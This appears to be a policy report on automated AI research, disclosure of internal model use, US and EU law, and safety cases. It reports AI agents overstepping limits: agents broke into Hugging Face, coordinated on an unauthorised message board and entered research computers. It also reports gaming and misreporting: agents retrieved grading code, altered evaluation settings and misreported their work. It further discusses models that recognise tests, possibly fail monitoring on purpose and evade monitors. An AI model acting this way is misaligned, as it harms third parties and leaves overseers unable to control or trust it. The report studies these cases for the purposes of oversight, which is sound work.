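Later results favour Anthropic's side somewhat. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, five points above the previous record and higher than expected from the earlier trend, but they caution that this is a single data point. In the same month, METR examined internal data from Anthropic and found that the company's models were accelerating AI progress. According to Naam, however,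 Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence from the published report.

A model can beat the trend for reasons other than automated research. Epoch AI's index had already begun to rise faster in late 2024, when companies taught models to reason at length before answering, long before agents did most of the coding. The computing capacity added each quarter has also grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. To credit automation with a faster trend, an analyst would have to separate its effect from those of new methods and additional chips, using records that only the companies hold.

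Automation could be having an effect even if the trend in AI progress stays unchanged. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need AI assistance just to maintain its previous pace. IFP considers it possible that even full automation would only allow the present trend to continue. A modest acceleration would also be hard to see at first. A company whose progress became 25% faster would be about three weeks ahead of trend after three months, which is easy to miss when major models appear months apart.

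### What the forecasts disagree about

Company leaders expect full automation soon. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. IFP also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in January 2026 that AI "may be only 1–2 years away" from autonomously building its next generation. These statements partly reflect the ambitions of people raising money to achieve them, although OpenAI did meet its September target by its own measurements. METR's simple model, which extends current trends, projects that AI will automate more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

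Google DeepMind, by contrast, says its latest Gemini model has reached neither of the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates a chance of about 31% that Google DeepMind will report crossing one by the end of 2027. Lambert forecasts a few years of lossy self-improvement without a fast takeoff, and Naam thinks the length of real-work tasks that AI can complete is growing far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Owen and Bye say that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", but that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

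Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI could automate 99% of research tasks by 2032 while the remaining 1% kept progress close to the steady pace Lambert expects. The argument for a fast takeoff also assumes that AI will soon acquire research taste or make it less necessary. The shadow evaluations and Epoch AI's test weaken the case for an early takeoff mainly by casting doubt on that assumption. They are weaker evidence against a takeoff several years away, because companies have since released stronger models and are working directly on improving their research taste.

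### What this means for oversight

The measurements support closer supervision of AI agents inside companies, even if progress never accelerates, but they do not justify restrictions that assume an intelligence explosion is already happening. Agents now write research code and monitor training runs, and they sometimes misreport what they have done. In July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks.

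Outsiders can see little of how well those controls work or how much AI is contributing. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI advertised GPT-5.6 Sol's help in training a smaller model, which it said saved researchers several weeks, but did not mention this help in the 81-page document describing the models' testing and safety. OpenAI says the law should require companies to report their progress towards self-improving AI. Naam, who doubts that a takeoff is near, also wants more disclosure, because he expects the data to show that the forecasts are wrong.

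Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier companies' progress depends on open-ended research and how much on improving scores that a computer can check, which may be the most useful missing fact. If most progress comes from improving such scores, today's agents could already speed it up considerably despite their poor research taste, but if the large gains come from new ideas, those agents are much further from replacing the people who come up with them.

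## What companies would disclose about internal models

Only AI companies have the records that would show how much of their progress comes from automated research. Any disclosure plan has to specify what companies report, to whom, how often, and whether the law requires it. Supporters of disclosure disagree about these choices. For example, Kokotajlo wants governments to require public reporting of internal capabilities. IFP also prefers publication but would keep the reporting of research figures voluntary.

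### What a report would cover

Charnock and colleagues propose fifteen questions about internal models, in four groups: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The capability questions cover how an internal model differs from publicly available models. A smaller copy of a public model has probably had similar safety training, but outsiders cannot assume this of an entirely new model. The usage questions cover what work the model does, how long it runs without a person steering it, and how much of its work people check. The type of work matters because a model that edits the code for training its successor can do more lasting damage than one that summarises research papers.

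Under safety mitigations, a company would describe its safeguards and say whether it had tried to defeat them. If it only had to describe them, it could truthfully report that it monitors its agents even if the agents could easily fool the monitor. The governance questions cover forbidden uses, who has access to the model, and what staff do when it behaves badly. For example, Anthropic has already disclosed that it set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before giving its staff wide access to Mythos Preview.

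For companies that find fifteen questions too many, Charnock and colleagues pick out four that they think offer large benefits at little cost or risk:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- Broadly, how do its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

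Officials would learn a good deal from this shortlist about the risk of losing control of a model. It is less useful for judging whether a few people could misuse one, because it omits the question about who has access.

### Signs that AI is taking over research

To find out whether automation is spreading, officials would also need figures they can compare over time. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) lists candidates from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. People from both sides of the takeoff debate contributed, including Sayash Kapoor and the AI Futures Project's Thomas Larsen. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines 14 measures and examines the weaknesses of each.

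A company may want to exaggerate its figures for how much research AI does, because high figures can attract investors, or to understate them for fear that the government will intervene.

The internal–external gap would show how far public tests of AI lag behind the best systems. Toner and colleagues rate it as fairly easy to collect. A company could make the gap look small by choosing a test on which both models score close to 100%. If the public model scores 94% and the internal one 97%, they seem almost equal, though the internal model fails half as often. Charnock and colleagues suggest two public tests of engineering and research skill, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge that the strongest models may soon be too capable for these tests to measure.

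The share of computing power that goes to experiments designed by AI would show how much managers trust its research taste, which was lacking in the shadow evaluations. Because chips are scarce, managers are unlikely to give many of them to an agent whose ideas usually fail. But a company could easily change which experiments it counts as designed by AI. If an agent proposes twenty experiments and a researcher approves one, the company could credit either of them with the design.

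Chan and colleagues suggest measuring spending on computing as a percentage of all research spending, which is cruder but harder to relabel. Companies already record both amounts for budgets and taxes. The percentage should rise as AI replaces paid researchers, but it also rises when chips become more expensive or a company does a larger training run.

Toner and colleagues consider the size of the tasks that people delegate to AI especially valuable to know. Longer tasks suggest that agents are becoming more capable, and they also give unnoticed mistakes more time to spread. But a company could report its longest successful task to attract investors, or divide a week-long project into two hundred ten-minute tasks and report the average to reassure a regulator. Officials would therefore need to know how long agents run without human steering, both typically and at most.

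The frequency of human review shows whether people are keeping up with the work they delegate, but only if the review is thorough. Suppose ten reviewers each have six hours a day to check the changes that AI agents make to the training code. If the agents submit 120 changes a day, each can get half an hour of review. If they submit 1,200, each can get only three minutes, but the company can still report that people review 100% of changes. Chan and colleagues propose a more demanding measure, in which the company randomly samples AI-produced work and records how many defects it contained, how long they took to find, and what kind of review the work had received.

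Algorithmic progress is the metric that comes closest to showing whether automation is speeding up AI development. One way to measure it is to compare how much computing power a company needs to reach the same test score this year and last year. If it needs half as much, its methods have become twice as efficient. The result depends on the size of the experiment. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small experiment and 26 times as efficient in one that used 30 times more computing power. A company could therefore report the experiment size that gave the result it wanted. The measure can also show progress when a mediocre score takes less computing power to reach but the best achievable score hasn't improved.

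These figures all describe what companies have already done, so they may lag behind events. A fall in human review could still warn of future accidents, and the public could learn of a large gap between internal and released models before the internal model comes out. Benchmarks give earlier warning, since a model can usually do a task before a company relies on it. Toner and colleagues order research skills from engineering, to running experiments, to having ideas, to setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the last two, and they warn that little evidence about those skills may appear until shortly before full automation.

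Progress in the last stage of automation is the hardest to see in the figures. By Amdahl's law, if AI does 98% of a project's work almost instantly, the project runs 50 times faster than it would with people alone. At 99%, it runs 100 times faster. An official could easily mistake that one-point increase for noise, even though it doubles the project's speed.

Even accurate figures might not settle the argument between the two camps. Workshop participants who expected a takeoff could dismiss a bottleneck as a temporary software fault, and those who did not could say that AI was only finishing the easy tasks. The case for collecting the figures is stronger if officials want to monitor a company's activities than if they want to learn whose forecast is right.

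### Who reads the report, and when

Publication lets more experts examine what companies disclose. Kokotajlo estimates that his proposals, which include access to the models, would put 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower into checking companies' safety arguments and studying their models. Publication also lets citizens judge whether officials are doing their job. But METR has pointed out that a company that must publish everything it finds has a reason not to look very hard. Confidential reports reduce that pressure, provided the agency receiving them has staff who can understand them and the authority to act.

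Most proposals combine public and private disclosure. Charnock and colleagues want a public summary and a fuller private version for regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would publish how they train their models to behave well, since this seldom exposes a weakness, but keep the workings of their monitoring systems private, since thieves or a misaligned model could exploit those details. Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, would likewise send regulators most of the information about threats from a company's own employees and keep it out of the public summary. Governments could publish the most commercially sensitive figures as industry-wide totals that don't reveal any single company's position.

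Companies can also let an outside evaluator examine private material and publish its conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering, and to non-public data about how the companies used them. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This helped readers judge how much the redactions mattered without seeing the redacted material. Four rival companies accepted this scrutiny at the same time, but the exercise was a voluntary pilot.

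Charnock and colleagues prefer that companies report on their internal use of models every 90 days, or sooner if that use changes significantly. If a company reported on 1 January and put a much stronger model to work on 10 February, it would report again in February instead of waiting until April. Companies could instead add a section on internal use to the "system card" they already publish when they release a model, which describes its tests and safeguards. This would be convenient, but it would leave out models that are never released, and staff rushing to meet a release date might do the new section badly.

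A fixed reporting schedule is easy to enforce, whereas a rule requiring updates after significant changes relies on the company to notice and admit them. Charnock and colleagues favour a test proposed by Maheshwari's group, under which a company updates its report when something invalidates its previous safety case. The length of the update would depend on how much had changed, so a quarter with few changes might need only a short confirmation. Charnock and colleagues would also require a company to report new research uses even when it considered its existing safety case adequate.

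### Whether the law should require it

Voluntary disclosure has a poor recent record. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which Kapoor co-wrote, reports an average score of 40 out of 100 for major AI developers, down from 58 the year before. The scores aren't strictly comparable because the 2025 edition introduced new questions, and the index covers much more than internal use. Still, an 18-point fall is evidence against the idea that companies will become more open without government intervention.

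Participants in the CSET workshop who had worked in government urged caution and praised frontier companies' willingness to share information informally with agencies. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make companies more guarded by giving their lawyers more say over what they share. An engineer who might once have answered an official's question over the phone would refer it to the legal department, and the agency could get a document that meets the legal requirements but have fewer useful conversations. A statute could also lock in questions that soon become outdated. Toner and colleagues suggest that officials use informal requests, invited testimony and voluntary partnerships where they can.

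The warning describes a real drawback, but it is a better argument for drafting a law carefully than for having none. Informal sharing depends on goodwill, and a company can stop sharing just when its research becomes most sensitive. Journalists, legislators and outside scientists may learn nothing from such sharing. A law could let an agency revise the questions so that they are less likely to become outdated, though lawyers would still vet the answers.

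IFP wants Congress to require companies to publish their plans for managing risk and the documents that specify how their models should behave, to report incidents to the government, and to protect whistleblowers. It wants companies to volunteer research metrics, such as the use of computing power or the size of delegated tasks, rather than be required by law to publish them. It asks employees to press their managers to publish these figures, and suggests that industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum help restore earlier habits of openness, as when OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020.

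The division makes sense for such immature measures, since companies still define tasks, reviews and experiments differently. But reporting the figures most likely to reveal an acceleration would remain optional. IFP itself says the "extraordinary public interest" in company-level information about automated research outweighs commercial sensitivity. If so, a confidential legal duty to report a few rough figures seems easier to justify than IFP allows. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop systems for confidential reporting, which could cover figures such as the share of spending that goes to computing.

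### Whether disclosure would help rivals

Companies could object that even a brief disclosure gives away valuable information. A rival that learns an unreleased model can do something new knows that the problem is solvable. It can then drop less promising research and use the news to persuade investors to pay for more chips. If the disclosure shows which kind of training produced the improvement, the rival saves even more time. On the fast-takeoff view, saving a few months could matter a great deal, so people who fear an intelligence explosion should take this objection especially seriously.

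The AI Futures Project post responds that company leaders and officials tend to exaggerate this drawback. Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to discover internal capabilities anyway, and he doubts that an argument for a model's safety would help anyone build a better model. IFP adds that most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the general technical measures it wants published. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies do not know about.

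These replies are persuasive about safeguards and human review, since a competitor gains almost nothing from learning that experts check 70% of another company's code changes. The replies are less persuasive about sudden jumps in capability, because a smaller company may have no spies and could benefit from knowing what is possible. Delaying disclosure or publishing broad ranges instead of exact figures would help. Applying the rule to every domestic company would also help, since each would learn from the others. Foreign companies outside the law would still learn from these disclosures without having to make their own.

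Nobody has measured how much time these disclosures would save a rival. Without that measurement, the objection that disclosure would help rivals is a good reason to keep details of training methods and exact computing budgets out of public reports. It is a weak reason to withhold them from a regulator that can keep them confidential, and an even weaker reason to withhold basic facts about safeguards.

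### A sample disclosure

The next page shows what a quarterly report might look like under these proposals. The company (Northfield), its models and all the figures are invented.

| Northfield: internal use of Heron 4, January to March | Public version | Added for the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Newly trained model, in internal use since 9 February; customers use Heron 3 | Planned date for a decision on release |
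| Difference from public model | Completes 58% of our engineering test, against 41% for Heron 3; much better at finding security flaws | Full results of the security tests |
| Work it does | Writes code, runs experiments, produces training data | Which stages of training it can alter |
| Time without human steering | Typically 40 minutes; one run in ten exceeds 9 hours | Actions it may take without approval |
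| Human review of changes to training code | 71%, down from 88% last quarter | Typical review lasts 6 minutes; staff later found faults in 2% of reviewed changes and 5% of the rest |
| Experimental computing power used on AI-designed experiments | Between 10% and 25% | 19%, up from 8% |
| Algorithmic progress | Included in an industry average | Computing power needed for a fixed score fell 30%, after a 22% fall last quarter |
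| Safeguards | A second model monitors every session; staff approve large training runs | The monitor caught 83 of 100 staged sabotage attempts |
| Incidents | Two attempts to avoid monitoring; no harm outside the company | Full account of each attempt and our response |
| Access | About 900 employees | Roles of the 14 people who can use a version that refuses nothing |

A regulator reading this page would probably ask first about the fall in human review. The share of changes that no human reviewed more than doubled, from 12% to 29%, but the page doesn't give the total number of changes. If Heron 4 had doubled that total, Northfield would have let through nearly five times as many unreviewed changes as in the previous quarter.

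## What laws require for models that are never released

No law in force in the United States would require a real company to publish a page like Northfield's. The state laws that mention internal use have more general requirements: a public description of how the company manages catastrophic risks and a confidential summary of its own risk assessments. IFP points out that these laws require no disclosures specific to automated research. A company does not have to tell officials, for example, what share of code changes people review or how much computing power goes to AI-designed experiments.

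### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a report on a new model's uses and risks when it deploys the model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so no report is required for a model that stays inside the company.

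The duties that do cover internal use apply to "large" frontier developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight. It must also explain how the company reviews its risk assessments before deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".

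Kwon and Casper note that the law never defines "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff using the model, the hours it runs, or how much the company relies on its work. A company that gave a new model to 200 researchers could call this a trial. But once a company has published a framework, failing to follow it is a violation. This gives the framework some force, but it also gives the company a reason to promise little.

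SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer can choose another reasonable schedule by telling the office in writing. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Kwon and Casper note that the office receives no underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but to enforce that ban, an official would first have to find out that a statement was false.

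Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These reports are confidential. From 2027 the office will send the governor and legislature an annual report on incidents, with the companies' identities removed.

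The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company just above the revenue threshold takes in that much in less than 18 hours, so the fine alone is unlikely to change its behaviour, though the publicity might.

A revenue threshold also suits a law about products better than one about internal use. A well-funded company that kept its best model for research and sold very little could stay below $500 million in revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework or quarterly summaries. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the company could not be fined under that clause for failing to report.

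### New York's RAISE Act

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's law, including its computing and revenue thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports that the act requires.

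The best-known difference is that New York requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. California's period starts when a company discovers an incident, so a company still investigating could say it had not yet discovered one. New York's starts, at the latest, when the company learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

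New York also requires large developers to register, renew every two years, and pay the office's costs. Kwon and Casper explain that registration is useful because a regulator cannot question a company without knowing that the law covers it. But the register will list companies and their owners, not the models they use internally. Unlike California, New York will require a company to get the office's agreement to report less often than every three months.

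Neither state specifies which changes to an internal model require a new report. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little further and connects it to another tool every few days through February. By March the model may be much more capable. Under both laws, the company uses its own criteria to decide whether those changes were substantial, and officials may not learn about them until the next quarterly summary.

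### Whether the EU AI Act applies at all

The European Union's AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, says it is an open question whether the Act covers it. The answer largely depends on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A model is what training produces, and a system is the model plus the software and tools that let someone use it. The Act covers systems that a company "puts into service", which includes supplying them for its own use. For general-purpose models it refers only to "placing on the market", so a company could argue that a model it never sells is outside the Act.

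Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) finds this argument unpersuasive. Employees usually use a model through a system that gives it tools and permissions. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The same recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers, except that models with systemic risk, which include frontier models, should always be subject to the relevant obligations. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do, so the paper's argument is strong but not conclusive.

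The Act also has two exceptions for research. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model or system into service. Apollo Research reads this exception as ending when internal use begins. Article 2(6) excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research. A company might claim this exception for a model used only for AI research, but the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product, and building the next commercial model is plainly aimed at a product. Apollo Research accepts that the European Commission could define scientific research more broadly.

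Where a model is used could matter as much as these definitions. The Act can apply to an American company that makes an internal system available to its staff in Europe, or sends them the system's output. If only employees in California used the model and its output, the company would have a much stronger case that the Act did not apply.

Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Code covers more of what happens before release. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, and Pistillo notes that the Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of such risks. They must also report serious incidents, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, even if they never release the model. Fines under the Act can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For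 a large company, this is the highest maximum fine under any of these laws.

However, the Code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities and test results only when a company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper explain that if an internal model does not count as placed on the market, European officials see mainly a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The dispute over two phrases therefore affects how much officials learn about the model itself.

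### Two federal bills

Kwon and Casper describe an earlier federal proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, which would require developers to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on releasing a model that does not comply, which would not deter a company that plans to use the model only internally.

The *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a bipartisan House bill, is closer to the state laws but fixes some of their weaknesses. It drops the word "extensively", so a company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally at all. Large developers would send quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over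 three years. That would cover many companies that spend far more than they earn, but a company with no revenue would still be exempt.

The FRONTIER Act would also remove a condition in the state laws, under which theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, lists four kinds of reportable incident, three of which require no harm. Developers would have 72 hours to report, and each day of a continuing violation could cost another $1 million. A report 30 days late could therefore cost up to $30 million, compared with $1 million in California.

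In exchange, companies would get a single national standard. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would stop states from imposing new obligations on auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could still receive the federal reports and sue over violations. The bill omits one state requirement, that a company's framework explain how it manages the risk that an internal model will get around oversight. The Commerce Department could restore this requirement by regulation.

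The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in the House in June, would require reports about what a model does or can do, even when no harm follows. A company would have seven days to tell the Secretary of Commerce if a model tried to evade oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to computer systems. It would also have to report an internal model that, unprompted, showed it could greatly speed up or automate AI research, if the company believed this could seriously affect national security or public safety. No other law or bill described here makes automated research reportable in itself. Companies would also have to report near misses, in which only luck or an outsider's action prevented serious harm.

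This bill would give companies unusual protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate the company or enforce other laws against it, although they could use it to prevent harm. This responds to METR's concern that a company has little reason to look for problems it must then disclose. However, officials who learned of a violation from a report would have to prove it with other evidence. Companies that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day. The Secretary would decide which models the bill covers, so its reach is hard to judge in advance.

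Neither bill has advanced quickly. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

| Law or bill | Does it reach internal use? | Who receives reports | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
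|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, for large developers; incident duty covers all frontier developers | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Yes, on nearly the same terms | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (in force) | Disputed | European Commission's AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
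| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, without the word "extensively" | Commerce Department; state attorneys general who opt in | 72 hours | $1 million per violation per day |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Yes, for models the Secretary designates | Commerce Department, which informs congressional leaders | 7 days | $2 million per violation per day |

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

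IFP states that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose this incident. New York's law was not yet in effect, but its definition of a critical safety incident is the same as California's, so one analysis serves for both. The definition has four parts:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
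- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A break-in that injures nobody clearly does not meet the conditions about weights or loss of control. It fits the type of event in the catastrophic risk condition well, since the laws' examples include a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model that evades its developer's control. But the laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. An attack on one company's computers could be very serious and still cause far less harm than that.

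The condition about deception is less clear. OpenAI could say that the agents escaped their restrictions without deceiving anyone, and that breaking into a model-sharing platform is far less serious than killing 50 people. A prosecutor could reply that hundreds of agents deceived their developer by coordinating where nobody was supposed to see them, and that such agents make a catastrophe more likely. The laws exclude deception that occurs in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, not their willingness to deceive it. IFP's statement is probably right, because a company could reasonably decide that it had nothing to report, but the laws' wording is less clear than IFP suggests.

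IFP's claim is stronger if disclosure means telling the public. Even a reportable incident would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and the public might eventually have seen it as an unnamed case in an annual report. The state might also have learned something from OpenAI's next quarterly summary, though SB 53 does not require summaries to mention particular incidents. Hugging Face could itself have reported the attack, since the office accepts reports from the public, but the office does not have to review them.

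The FRONTIER Act would very probably have required a report within 72 hours, because it covers loss of control even when no one is injured. The bill does not define loss of control, so a company might argue that it never lost control of agents it later stopped, but that would be hard to argue after the agents had attacked another company. In a statement published by the Office of Rep. Obernolte, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Erin Houchin cited that week's escape of an AI system from its developer's testing environment as a reason to support the bill. A month later, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to include rules on containing AI systems. Those rules would address the escape itself, whereas a reporting duty applies only afterwards.

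The AI Incident Reporting Act fits the case even better, because it requires companies to report unauthorised access to computer systems. It excludes behaviour that appears only because an evaluation was designed to produce it and that reveals nothing about how the model would act in real use. OpenAI might have tried to use this exclusion, since it was testing the agents' ability to hack. But the agents left the test to attack a real company, and that behaviour could hardly meet the second condition.

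Under European law, whether OpenAI had to report the agents' attack depends on how it was using the model beforehand. If it was only testing the model, Article 2(8) might exclude the whole episode. If staff in Europe were already working with it, OpenAI would find it much harder to avoid the Code's duty to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

### Suing after the fact

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). The state could sue whether or not the attack qualified as a critical safety incident. Lawsuits have advantages over reporting rules. Legislators do not have to predict what will go wrong, and a court can order a company to produce internal records that no quarterly summary would contain. A large judgment would also deter other companies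 more than a $1 million fine.

However, the suit came four months after the attack, and such suits depend on someone outside the company finding out what happened. In this case there was an outside victim, OpenAI spoke publicly about the break-in, and METR investigated it. Companies that see others sued after being open may disclose less themselves. The AI Incident Reporting Act would limit that effect by keeping a company's reports out of court, while still allowing a state to sue on evidence it obtained elsewhere.

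Lawsuits are much less useful when nobody outside the company is harmed. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents gained access to the company's research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. There was no outside victim to complain. If OpenAI had not disclosed the incident, officials would have needed a reporting duty that covers loss of control without injury, or an employee willing to tell them, to find out about it.

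## Safety cases and who checks them

A safety case is a document that a company writes before any incident to explain why it expects nothing to go seriously wrong. It has four parts: a claim that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use, an argument for that claim, the evidence behind the argument, and the limits beyond which the claim no longer applies.

To write a safety case, a company would take one model and one use, and argue from test results that the risk is low enough. Companies already publish documents that look similar. A test result is a single piece of evidence. If a monitor catches 83 of 100 staged sabotage attempts, somebody still has to argue that 83 is enough. A system card gathers many such results, but a company can publish one without arguing that the results add up to safety. A safety framework covers models that do not exist yet, so it cannot show that any particular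 model is safe.

Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that government inspections had been too superficial to test how well the operator managed safety. He recommended that each operator identify its platform's major hazards and show the regulator that it had them under control. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992, which moved the burden of proof about a platform's safety from the regulator to the operator.

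A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people stop looking for the danger. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The engineers who wrote its safety case had missed the fire hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident, reported in 2009 that they had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for thirty years. He also found that the independent adviser had not done its job properly.

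### A small example

Suppose a company wants its researchers to use a new model, M, until the end of March. A very short safety case might look like this (the details are invented).

| Part of the safety case | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Using model M for AI research until 31 March poses an acceptably low risk of catastrophe. |
| Behaviour argument | M will not try to cause serious harm. In 2,000 alignment tests it never sabotaged its task or attacked a safeguard. |
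| Safeguards argument | If M did try, we would stop it. We told M to get past our monitoring in 200 trials, and the monitor caught it every time before it could do lasting damage. |
| Limits | The claim covers M as we tested it, with its present tools, and with staff approving every large training run. It lapses if any of these changes. |

The limits may matter most in a company that changes its models every few days. If engineers let M launch large training runs without approval on 10 February, the case lapses that day, even if its end date is later. The end date guards against slower changes, such as staff finding new ways to get better results from the same model.

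"Acceptably low" also needs a definition. An offshore operator has to satisfy a regulator, but an AI company in California or New York sets its own standard. Two AI companies could therefore both call their risk acceptably low even if one's risk is much higher than the other's.

### Two arguments with one weakness

The company gives two arguments because either would be enough. Weak safeguards do not matter much if M never attempts serious harm, and M's intentions matter less if the safeguards always work. Suppose reviewers put the chance of error at 5% for the behaviour argument and 10% for the safeguards argument. If the two errors are independent, the chance that both arguments are wrong is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

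Without independence, the calculation has to be

P(both wrong) = P(behaviour wrong) × P(safeguards wrong, given behaviour wrong).

Suppose M can tell when it is being tested. It might behave well in the alignment tests for that reason. It might also fail the monitoring trials on purpose, making the company's monitor look better than it is. If the safeguards argument is wrong whenever the behaviour argument is, the last term is 100% and the chance that both are wrong is 5%, ten times the reviewers' figure, although neither of their original estimates has changed.

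Even a less likely shared flaw would account for most of the chance that both arguments are wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a flaw that defeats both arguments, and all other errors are independent. If the arguments still have total error chances of 5% and 10%, the chance that both are wrong is about 2.2%, more than four times the figure for full independence.

These percentages measure how likely it is that the company has no sound reason to rule out a catastrophe. They are not the probability of a catastrophe, since M might do little harm even then. They also depend on either argument being enough on its own. If the claim needed both arguments to be right, and their errors were independent, the chance of the case failing would be 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%. Adding steps to a safety case can therefore weaken it if each new step also has to be true.

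### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a valve on an oil platform, an AI model may behave differently when it suspects that someone is watching, and models increasingly suspect this. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before their release, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. That does not necessarily mean the model was sure it was being tested. A model that suspected a test everywhere, including in real work, might also behave well everywhere.

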